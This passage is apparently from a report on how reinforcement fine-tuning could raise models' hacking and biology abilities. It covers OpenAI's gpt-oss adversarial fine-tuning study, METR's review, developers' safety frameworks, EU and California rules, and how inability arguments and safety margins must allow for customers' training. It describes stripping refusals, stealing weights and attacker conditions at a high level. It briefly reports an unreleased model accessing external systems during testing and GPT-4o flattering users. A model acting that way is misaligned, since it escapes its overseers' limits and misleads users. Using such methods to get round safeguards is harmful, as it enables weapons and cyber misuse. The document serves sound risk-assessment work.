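where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt and $\alpha$ reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If $\alpha$ is one, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, the model repeats its mistakes so often that 100 attempts are worth only ten independent ones. By this rough estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues consider that feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but a deterrent to someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

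### Why the cybersecurity run added so little

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the changes that helped in biology didn't help with cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing was rarely useful. Even after training, in 74 percent of attempts the model didn't try to browse, and in only 4 percent did it find something helpful. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of attempting it, which could be a mild form of refusal. But OpenAI's trained version, which had its refusals removed, did little better.

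The other reason is that most failures came from weak general skill as an agent rather than a lack of security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. It had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that require these skills, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a little more training on security tasks alone made no significant difference.

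This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Doing so would require repeating the run on a model that had received less reinforcement learning. RFT improved security skills considerably in experiments by Normann and colleagues and by Xiaomi, but both groups used much smaller models, which had more to learn, and tested them on tasks much like those in training. OpenAI tested its model on harder challenges than those it was trained on.

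The choice of challenges may have mattered more than their number. Microsoft trained its ThinkingBox model successfully on even fewer tasks, but it chose tasks that the starting model solved some of the time. The released gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges. If it solved many of them on every attempt, it would have learned almost nothing from training on those.

OpenAI also reported its cybersecurity results as pass@12. This metric suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it obscures gains in reliability, which are what RFT most often produces. If training raises the success rate on a challenge from 20 to 60 percent, pass@12 rises only from 93 to nearly 100 percent. The gpt-oss run may therefore have made the model more reliable without the main results showing it.

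The failure of SFT has a simpler explanation, which is that gpt-oss had little to learn from the examples. They came from a predecessor of o3, and even o3 was only slightly better than gpt-oss on these challenges. In the experiments where SFT helped most, a weak model copied a much stronger one.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. METR worked from a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of earlier tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

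METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency.

| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA scores are sound | Fixed a version that had overstated scores, and retested all the models |
| Train on biology tasks closer to ProtocolQA | Added procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change as the model gets more attempts or computing power | Published plots |
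| State the assumed attacker's money, skill and data | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from genuine failures | Reported results for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

The review therefore improved the experiment as well as its description. Without it, OpenAI might have trained the model on less relevant data and measured it with a faulty test. METR counted eight of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while OpenAI counted nine. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. It declined an urgent suggestion to run every test with a stronger setup, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI expected little benefit because it had already tried something similar in cybersecurity.

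OpenAI has not shared its criteria for rating a model High in biology. This is a serious problem, because outsiders can see that the trained gpt-oss scored slightly below o3, but not how far either model was from High. Before this study, o3 had beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, but OpenAI has not confirmed that a model becomes High once it passes that test as well. It first told METR that it makes a "holistic" judgment, then that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The margin in biology may have been thin, since METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a month before it released gpt-oss.

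METR was not fully independent either. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper on these criteria.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model and benefit from the company's data and spending for free.

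### How much the result can support

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that one round of RFT by a skilled team, with modest data and tools, did not take gpt-oss-120b past o3 in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and covered some skills poorly. The cybersecurity set, for instance, had many code-breaking puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents had only basic tools, although other researchers have improved results with systems that track progress and divide work among several agents.

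An attacker might also add knowledge that RFT can't supply. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the model's original training data and reduced the share of some other biology data. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much of the reduced data, and found no clear difference in biology scores. Restoring the reduced data might therefore help an attacker little, though Wallace and colleagues concede that restoring the filtered documents could still help. A later paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), reports that filtering worked well in models that handle proteins but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. These models are specialized, so the result may not apply to language models.

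OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. It compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that the release might add slightly to biological abilities but would not greatly advance them. OpenAI did not give the other models the extra training or, in most tests, a browser. They would probably have scored higher with both, which strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little. However, nobody knew how dangerous those models could become after such training. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release seeming important.

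The result is also dated. The model gained little in cybersecurity mainly because it was a mediocre agent, and newer open-weight models are much better agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 percent and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling scored 77.6 percent in July 2026, though the two companies ran the test separately. On DeepSWE, another test of software agents, Amazon (2026) reported scores of 77.9 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 percent for its own Ergo, both above the closed GPT-5.5's 69.2 percent. A model that manages its time and tools well may learn more from security exercises than gpt-oss could.

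Falling short of o3 is no longer reassuring either. In 2025 OpenAI considered all its models well below High in cybersecurity. A year later it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but below Critical, the next threshold, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about half a year in cybersecurity, so a developer repeating the test today could start with a model near the High threshold.

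### Tests of later open-weight models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this kind of test, worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning, a necessary step before a developer publishes weights. Developers have been slow to adopt it. Meta left the test out when it assessed its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model in May 2026, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to include the test in future.

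The closest repetition of OpenAI's test is Thinking Machines Lab's study of Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Inkling-Small (276 billion), which the company released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities", in which it trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested their weapons-related and hacking abilities. These versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company did not publish scores.

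Thinking Machines Lab repeated only half of OpenAI's experiment. It describes removing refusals, but not training the models to get better at biology or hacking. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) therefore presents the altered versions as a way to estimate "latent capability", meaning what the model can already do. For gpt-oss, removing refusals accounted for much of the gain in biology, but it would have revealed no extra capability in cybersecurity, where the model never refused.

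Thinking Machines Lab had outside help from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, which tried to bring out dangerous abilities in Inkling before release. FAR.AI found nothing that would add meaningfully to the risk already posed by existing open-weight models. This is useful evidence about the model as released, but doesn't show what abilities someone could add by fine-tuning it with a grader.

The omission is notable because Thinking Machines Lab sells the necessary training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company made Inkling available on Tinker when it published the model's weights. Customers could start training Inkling against their own graders that day.

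## How developers' evaluations and official rules treat reinforcement fine-tuning

Few AI companies' safety policies call for evaluators to train a model before its release, and fewer specify reinforcement learning. Companies often remove a model's refusals before testing it, which shows what the model can already do but not what a customer could add by training it with a grader. Legislators and regulators have mostly dealt with later training by measuring the computing power it uses, and RFT needs little.

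### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned models. In the December 2023 beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI noted that fine-tuning for a particular domain may better bring out a model's capabilities, and it planned to test versions fine-tuned for specific kinds of misuse. In version 2, from April 2025, the company asks evaluators to match the access attackers will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will publish. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

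The timing supports Adler's concern, because OpenAI opened RFT on o4-mini to verified organizations the next month. However, OpenAI went further than its written rule by testing a fine-tuned o4-mini, and METR later received transcripts of those tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests can miss abilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as regarding "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound". This is the right attitude, but it doesn't set a margin for the abilities that tests miss. If a model scores 10 points below the level that would worry OpenAI, the company still has to estimate whether a customer's training would add 5 points or 30. These rules may change soon, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach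 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, told evaluators to use 1 percent of a model's training compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer before a capability threshold. Anthropic later dropped both numerical rules. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1 percent would be $1 million, about the budget OpenAI later assumed for its gpt-oss attacker.

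In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with requirements that evaluators match the effort expected of attackers and informally estimate how further research would improve the model. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic methods such as taking the best of several attempts, so Anthropic was far from testing what RFT could add.

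Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still listed fine-tuning among the resources a realistic attacker might use, alongside expert prompting and supporting software. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, does not mention fine-tuning by customers.

Two passages in version 3.4 are still relevant to RFT. For advanced biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against misuse of altered models, "including via stolen or modified model weights". Its example of an attacker is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. Such an attacker could afford a lot of RFT on stolen weights, so an assessment of theft that considers only the model as Anthropic trained it would be incomplete.

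Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set an unusually specific goal of retesting models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more processing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This schedule was based on Google's own progress, not its customers'. Later versions rely on early-warning tests, meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) added a second set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

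An early-warning test leaves a margin before the model reaches the capability the test is meant to warn about. If Google bases that margin on its own next few months of work, it may be too small for a customer who spends those months training the model on a single task.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, one of 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the clearest rule on fine-tuning. It asks evaluators to fine-tune a model to improve its performance on the ability they are testing, taking into account the resources of the relevant attackers. Microsoft also plans to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. The fine-tuning rule covers reinforcement fine-tuning without naming it, so an evaluator could satisfy it with supervised fine-tuning alone.

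The other policies on METR's list are less useful here. Amazon's, also from February 2025, calls for evaluators to find the outer limits of a model's dangerous abilities and to test again before major updates. But Amazon sells RFT on Nova 2 Lite and has published Ergo's weights, so others can change a model considerably without any update from Amazon. xAI's August 2025 framework sets a limit of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This limit offers no protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove its refusals.

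DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and Thinking Machines Lab are not among METR's 12. This gap is significant because their models are among the easiest for customers to train.

The table compares the policies with the tests some of these companies have published. "Silent" means the document doesn't address the point. The third column is empty for companies represented only by a framework, because a framework sets rules and normally doesn't report results.

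| Developer and document | Rule on fine-tuning | Training in a published test | Attacker's assumed resources | Margin or next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework version 2 (April 2025) | Fine-tune if the weights will be public | gpt-oss: mainly reinforcement learning, briefly SFT, in biology and cybersecurity | Seven-figure computing budget | Treats results as a lower bound, with no number |
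| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Silent on customers' fine-tuning | Mythos 5.1: version without refusals, in biology and chemistry | Millions of dollars for advanced weapons, but no figure for training | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, framework versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | General request to equip models with tools and other enhancements | | No training budget | Early-warning tests |
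| Microsoft, framework (February 2025) | Fine-tune on the ability being tested | | Those of the relevant attackers | At least every six months |
| Amazon, framework (February 2025) | Find the model's outer limits, by any method | | No training budget | Before major updates |
| xAI, framework (August 2025) | Limits harmful answers | | No training budget | No margin for customers' training |
| Meta, Code World Model report (May 2026) | Plans a fine-tuning test for future models | None | Not an expert in developing models | No date for the planned test |
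| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling documents (July 2026) | No general policy on METR's list | Refusals removed, in weapons and hacking | No budget published | No date published |

### How Anthropic tests its models

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a thorough evaluation that did not include capability training. Claude Fable 5.1, the version available to the public, has the same weights but stricter safeguards. Evaluators used several snapshots from training. For expert red teaming and some automated biology tests, they used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this didn't affect its conclusions.

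This resembles Thinking Machines Lab's test of Inkling, which also removed refusals but did not train the model against graders.

How much this omission matters depends on what Anthropic concludes about the model. Anthropic already treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon, and relies on safeguards such as classifiers and access controls to prevent this. The company doesn't claim the model is unable to give this help, so a customer's training couldn't disprove such a claim, though it could still make the danger worse.

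Anthropic does make such a claim about new weapons, concluding "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop them. Its reasons include the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, frequent overconfidence, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In the red teaming, the biology experts gave the model a median score of two out of four for how much it helped.

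RFT would probably affect these weaknesses unequally. Calibration is fairly easy to grade on questions with known answers, because a formula can reward a model for being confident only when it is right. Original ideas and strategic judgment are much harder to score. So the weaknesses that matter most to Anthropic's conclusion may also be among the hardest to train away, which supports its judgment. But some of its evidence comes from tests that a program can score. One of these, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, compares the model's results in designing RNA sequences with those of 57 people. Low scores on tests like this are weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because a model can be trained to raise an automatic score.

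Anthropic has trained models to measure a different risk, that competitors will distill Claude. According to rud.is (2026), a personal blog, the company's August 2026 Risk Report describes how Anthropic tested its defenses by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from Claude. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if a competitor collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model really improves on demanding tests of coding, hacking or biology.

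One defense shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Another has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shorten and reword the text Claude writes between tool calls. Both should make the transcripts less useful for SFT, which benefits most from a stronger model's full reasoning. They would do less to stop someone with a good grader, who might need Claude's transcripts only for the first few successes, after which an open-weight model could learn from its own attempts.

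These tests also show that a developer can estimate what outsiders would gain from training, including in the domains that worry it most. Extending the tests to RFT would take more work, because Anthropic would have to build graders as well as collect examples.

### Reasons for leaving reinforcement learning out

Developers rarely explain why they didn't train a model against a grader before release. The reasons they give, or that their rules imply, are persuasive for only some forms of access.

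OpenAI's rule ties fine-tuning to the release of weights. This link makes sense if outsiders can't train a closed model, but OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS have all sold RFT on closed models. The companies' control over customers' models may justify a release, but that is not an inability argument. The case for this link is much stronger for Claude, because none of the services described earlier sells RFT on it, so an attacker would have to steal the weights first.

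OpenAI also pointed to the extensive reinforcement learning that gpt-oss had already undergone. Returns usually shrink as training continues, but finished models can still improve on particular tasks, as Microsoft's ThinkingBox run showed.

A developer could support this argument with little extra work by using its own training records. Suppose it had already trained a model on thousands of varied hacking exercises, and the success rate on new exercises had stopped rising long before training ended. A customer with fewer exercises and less computing power would then be unlikely to add much on similar tasks. If the success rate was still rising when training stopped, a customer could continue from there. These records wouldn't rule out gains from a better method or on a different kind of task, but they would be more informative than a statement that the model had received a lot of reinforcement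 learning.

Meta's assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert is the weakest of the reasons, particularly for an open-weight model. Hosted services and AI agents now supply much of the expertise, and attackers could start from a model that a more skilled group has already improved.

Cost and time are more serious obstacles. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, though it has not given cost or time as a reason for avoiding reinforcement learning.

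Computing power is not usually the main expense for a large company. An earlier estimate put 40,000 long rollouts on Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $228,000. Three such runs in each of three domains would cost about $2 million, a small part of a leading company's budget but a heavy burden for a small developer of open-weight models. Building realistic tasks with reliable checks would take longer, and evaluators would have to repeat some of that work as models improved. A company that sells RFT has the least excuse for skipping these runs, because its customers will do the same kind of training anyway.

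Such tests are also risky themselves, because training a model to be better at hacking creates a more dangerous model that the developer must contain. In August 2026, eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A developer has good reason to delay malicious fine-tuning until it can run the tests safely, but if it releases the weights in the meantime, other people may run the same training with weaker precautions.

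### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the official document that deals most directly with elicitation. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

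Companies that sign the chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and, at a minimum, to match what the relevant attackers could realistically do. The code's examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing power for each answer. It doesn't distinguish SFT from reinforcement learning. But attackers can download an open-weight model and train it against a grader, and evaluators who use only prompts and tools would not match them. The code therefore seems to require some RFT for open-weight models wherever a grader could plausibly help an attacker.

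Signatories also agree to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment and for capabilities that evaluators may have missed. An inability argument needs a similar margin, but the code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Companies must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

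METR (2025) has published a model framework, drawn mainly from this chapter, to help companies write their own. It includes state-of-the-art elicitation, specified points at which to repeat evaluations, and estimates of when a company's models will reach higher risk tiers. METR warns that it doesn't consider the framework state of the art or believe the framework would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

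### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer who changes a model enough can become legally responsible for the result. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the customer becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

RFT will almost never reach that level. The table compares the Commission's test with other figures mentioned so far.

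| Rule or training run | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for elicitation, 2023 to 2024 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| Further training allowed for in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case | More than 10% |
| Commission's test for a new provider | More than 33% |

DeepSeek turned a base model into a strong reasoning model using about a ninth of the computing power at which an outside customer would have become the model's provider. Under Anthropic's old rule, DeepSeek's evaluators would have had about a quarter of the computing power needed to repeat the run.

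Customers often don't know how much computing power went into the original model. In that case, the Commission uses a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model. The law firm's training run from the earlier cost estimate shows how high even the lower figure is. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating the rollouts takes about two more. With 100 million tokens and the roughly 5 billion parameters that GPT-OSS-120B uses for each one, the total is

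$$(6+2)\times 5\times10^{9}\times10^{8}=4\times10^{18}$$

operations. A third of 10<sup>23</sup> is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, more than 8,000 times as much.

This result is sensible for the law firm, which shouldn't have to file documents in Brussels just for teaching a model to sort contract clauses. But the same rule applies to someone who trains a model on hacking exercises. The Commission's test measures the size of a modification rather than its effect, and a short training run can make a model reliable at something it could previously do only rarely. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a particularly dangerous modification differently, but customers have little reason to expect this.

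In practice, the EU leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, which has to anticipate what customers might do. That is reasonable if the developer follows the code's rules on elicitation and margins. If it doesn't, the customer's model might go untested for dangerous abilities.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mentions reinforcement learning only as part of the computing total that determines which developers it covers. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.

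Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, notes that this leaves out a well-funded start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model below the computing threshold. The start-up's status is less clear if the open-weight model was already above the threshold, because the law could be read to count the original training towards the start-up's total. That would make the start-up a frontier developer after a very small fine-tuning run, but it would still have fewer duties than OpenAI or Anthropic unless its revenue passed $500 million.

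Both companies have written separate documents to comply with such laws. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover California's act and the EU code. The company explains that its obligations under that document depend on legal computing thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

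Capability-based tiers suit RFT better than compute thresholds because they can reflect the capabilities gained in a short training run. They work only if someone measures the trained model. A developer can measure versions it trains itself or hosts for customers, but for models with downloadable weights, it can only test likely kinds of training in advance.

### Guidance from evaluators

Independent and government evaluators have given more practical advice than legislators. The most specific advice is in METR's review of the gpt-oss study, and developers could apply most of its recommendations to any test of RFT. If a report omits the attacker's budget, for instance, readers can't tell whether a small gain means the model had reached its limit or the evaluators stopped early.

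Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute helped write Goemans and colleagues' safety case template. Developers who use it must justify each step from a poor test score to the conclusion that a model can't cause harm, including the assumption that evaluators brought out the model's full ability. The researchers' warning that supervised fine-tuning can mislead evaluators is a good reason to try reinforcement learning as well. The template is a proposal, so developers don't have to follow it.

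The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach in its draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, revised in January 2025. NIST advises developers to consider how attackers might modify a model, including by fine-tuning, and to give this more consideration when they plan to publish the weights. The guidance is also voluntary and lets developers choose the training method and budget.

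## What an inability argument must assume about customers' training

Official guidance mostly lets developers decide how much training to try before release, so outsiders need to know what a developer assumed when it stopped. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require companies to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and have outside experts review them. Regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Even without that penalty, the list would show which facts about customers could make the developer's inability argument fail.

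### The premises

An inability argument that allows for RFT needs four premises:

1. The model scored below the dangerous level in the developer's tests.
2. The tests brought out the ability the model already had.
3. No likely user can add enough ability through RFT to reach the dangerous level.
4. All of this stays true for as long as anyone can use the model.

In symbols, the argument requires

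$$s+e+g(t)<T$$

at every time $t$ while the model is available. Here $s$ is the test score, $e$ is the ability that the tests missed, $g(t)$ is the most that a likely user could add by training at that time, and $T$ is the dangerous level. Adding scores like this is a simplification, but it shows where the evidence is thin. Developers measure $s$ directly and can reduce $e$ by testing harder. They usually know much less about $g$, which tends to grow as methods improve and prices fall.

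RFT makes $e$ and $g$ hard to separate. If a model solves a task once in 200 attempts and training raises that to one in two, a developer could describe the difference as ability that testing missed or ability that training added. Either description is fine, as long as the developer includes the difference in one of the two terms.

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues considers training only as part of elicitation and has no separate premise about customers' training. In its main example, the developer claims that the model can't raise a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, to the level of someone with one to three years of experience in cybersecurity. The developer supports this claim with low scores on capture-the-flag exercises and evidence that the exercises predict success in real attacks. When eliciting the model's capabilities, evaluators have to match what the attacker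 could foreseeably do, and the strictest standard includes fine-tuning. But the template discusses only supervised fine-tuning, so a developer could follow it and still leave out what RFT could add.

The template also recommends testing at least the easiest attacks, on the grounds that a model that can't enable these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This reasoning holds if every attacker uses the same model. The non-expert in the example has a budget of $1,000, while the template's moderately resourced states spend $1 million to $10 million on an operation. A state could train the model first, so the non-expert's failure is weak evidence of what the state could do. Even $1,000 now pays for a short RFT run on a trillion-parameter model.

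To account for changes after release, the template relies on evaluators to watch public leaderboards for new ways of improving similar models. It also recommends conservative thresholds because some people keep their improvements secret. Its plans for monitoring attacks, revising the safety case and taking the model offline in an emergency are attached to its claim about new kinds of attack, so a developer would have to extend them to familiar attacks that become feasible because someone has trained the model further.

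These weaknesses are typical of a first draft. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), language models estimated how likely each objection to a cyber misuse safety case was to hold. The models rated all but one as highly likely, although according to the paper, further work on the safety case should deal with most of them.

How long the premises must hold depends on how the developer releases the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until it is decommissioned. The developer can decommission a closed model, but copies of an open-weight model may stay in use indefinitely.

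### What an attacker needs

To add a dangerous ability through RFT, an attacker has to meet four conditions together.

| Condition | When it protects the developer's argument | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training | Nobody sells training on the model, and its weights stay private | Steal the weights |
| A working grader | Nobody can score the task quickly and accurately | Train on related exercises that software can score |
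| Some initial success | The model never succeeds, even partly | Start with worked solutions, hints or partial credit |
| Enough tasks and money | A useful run costs more than the attacker has | Reuse public tasks, or start from a version someone else has trained |

The developer needs to show only that every likely attacker lacks at least one of these, not necessarily the same one. A hobbyist may lack the money for long tasks, while a state-backed group may lack a grader for laboratory work.

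The same few groups are likely to meet several of the four conditions at once, because a rich group can buy tasks, hire experts to write worked solutions and rent processors. If one potential attacker in ten met each condition, treating the conditions as independent would suggest that only one in 10,000 met all four, which is probably too low. If any of these groups publishes its trained weights, other attackers can skip the training. The developer should therefore base its estimate on the best-equipped likely attacker, not the average one.

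These conditions apply only to RFT. Someone who has good worked solutions but no grader can use SFT, so a complete inability argument needs a similar premise about SFT.

### How access changes the argument

| | Closed, no fine-tuning | Closed, with RFT for sale | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can train the model | The developer, or a thief | Customers the provider accepts | Anyone with the hardware or a hosted service |
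| What limits the gain | Lack of access | Lack of a grader, initial success, tasks or money, plus the provider's controls | Lack of a grader, initial success, tasks or money |
| What the developer can do if it was wrong | Withdraw the model | Stop the training and disable the trained version | Warn people and stop offering downloads |

An inability argument is easiest to make for a closed model that customers can't fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart think that if evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access, this difference might justify assuming that tests for misuse brought out enough of the model's ability. The argument also depends on the developer's security, because someone who stole the model could train it. A customer could also train an open-weight model on the closed model's answers, but that would be a different model and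 would need its own safety case.

If the developer sells RFT, customers already have access to it. The developer can still argue that customers lack something else they would need, or that it would notice a dangerous project and stop it. The second claim makes this partly a control argument, so the developer also needs evidence that its monitoring works. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy, since replaced, that its safeguards might not pass the tests set for them if untrusted users had unmoderated access to fine-tuning.

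Once a model's weights are public, evaluators no longer have an advantage over users, who have the same access, more time and any methods that researchers publish later. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

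### Why a small gain can matter

Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and the model can't go back to fix a mistake, its chance of completing the attack is

$$0.6^5\approx 0.08$$

or 8 percent. If RFT raises the success rate to 80 percent per step, the chance becomes

$$0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

or 33 percent. A gain of 20 points per step, which is within the range that customers have achieved on ordinary tasks, makes the whole attack about four times as likely to succeed.

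A developer that tested only the whole attack could easily miss this. The starting model would have about a one-in-five chance of failing every time in 20 attempts. Even an accurate score of 8 percent might seem safe to a developer that considered 33 percent dangerous. The developer could see from scores for each step that one successful training run would bring the model to that level.

The same arithmetic can support an inability argument. Suppose RFT raises four of the steps to 80 percent, but nobody can grade the fifth and the model's success rate on it stays at 10 percent. The model would complete the whole attack only about 4 percent of the time. A developer that can identify such a step has a stronger argument than one that can only point to a low overall score. But the argument applies only to attackers who need the model's help with that step. An expert who can do that step reliably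 would succeed about 41 percent of the time with the trained model's help on the other four.

### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin sets the developer's threshold below the dangerous level of capability, so that a model that stays under the threshold should remain safe after the gains the developer expects from training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass to reach the threshold. Its example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed at a 10 percent success rate and treated the threshold as reached when the model passed half of the tasks. By that standard, the model in the five-step example would narrowly fail the task at its success rate of 60 percent per step, but would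 pass at 64 percent.

How much improvement a margin allows for also depends on which score the developer applies it to. Suppose again that the dangerous level is 80 percent per step, or 33 percent for the whole attack. A 20-point margin sets the alarm at 60 percent if it is applied to the per-step score, and at 13 percent if it is applied to the whole-attack score. A model reaches 13 percent on the whole attack when it scores about 66 percent per step, which leaves room for a gain of only 14 points per step. A customer whose training added 20 points per step could therefore push a model past the dangerous level even though it had passed the test.

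Davidson and colleagues measure gains by estimating how many times more computing power the original training would have needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the original training. In the example closest to RFT, language models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. This took about 0.04 percent of the original computing power but was worth more than a 22-fold increase.

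Those models were small and had not previously been fine-tuned for programming, so today's reasoning models would probably gain less. Still, the result suggests that a sixfold buffer like the one Anthropic used to require can be too small for a narrow skill. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed for changes that customers made through its fine-tuning products and for theft of the weights, but warned that these effects were very difficult to estimate. A developer that has trained its own model against a good grader can at least start its estimate from a measured gain.

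### Limiting and monitoring training

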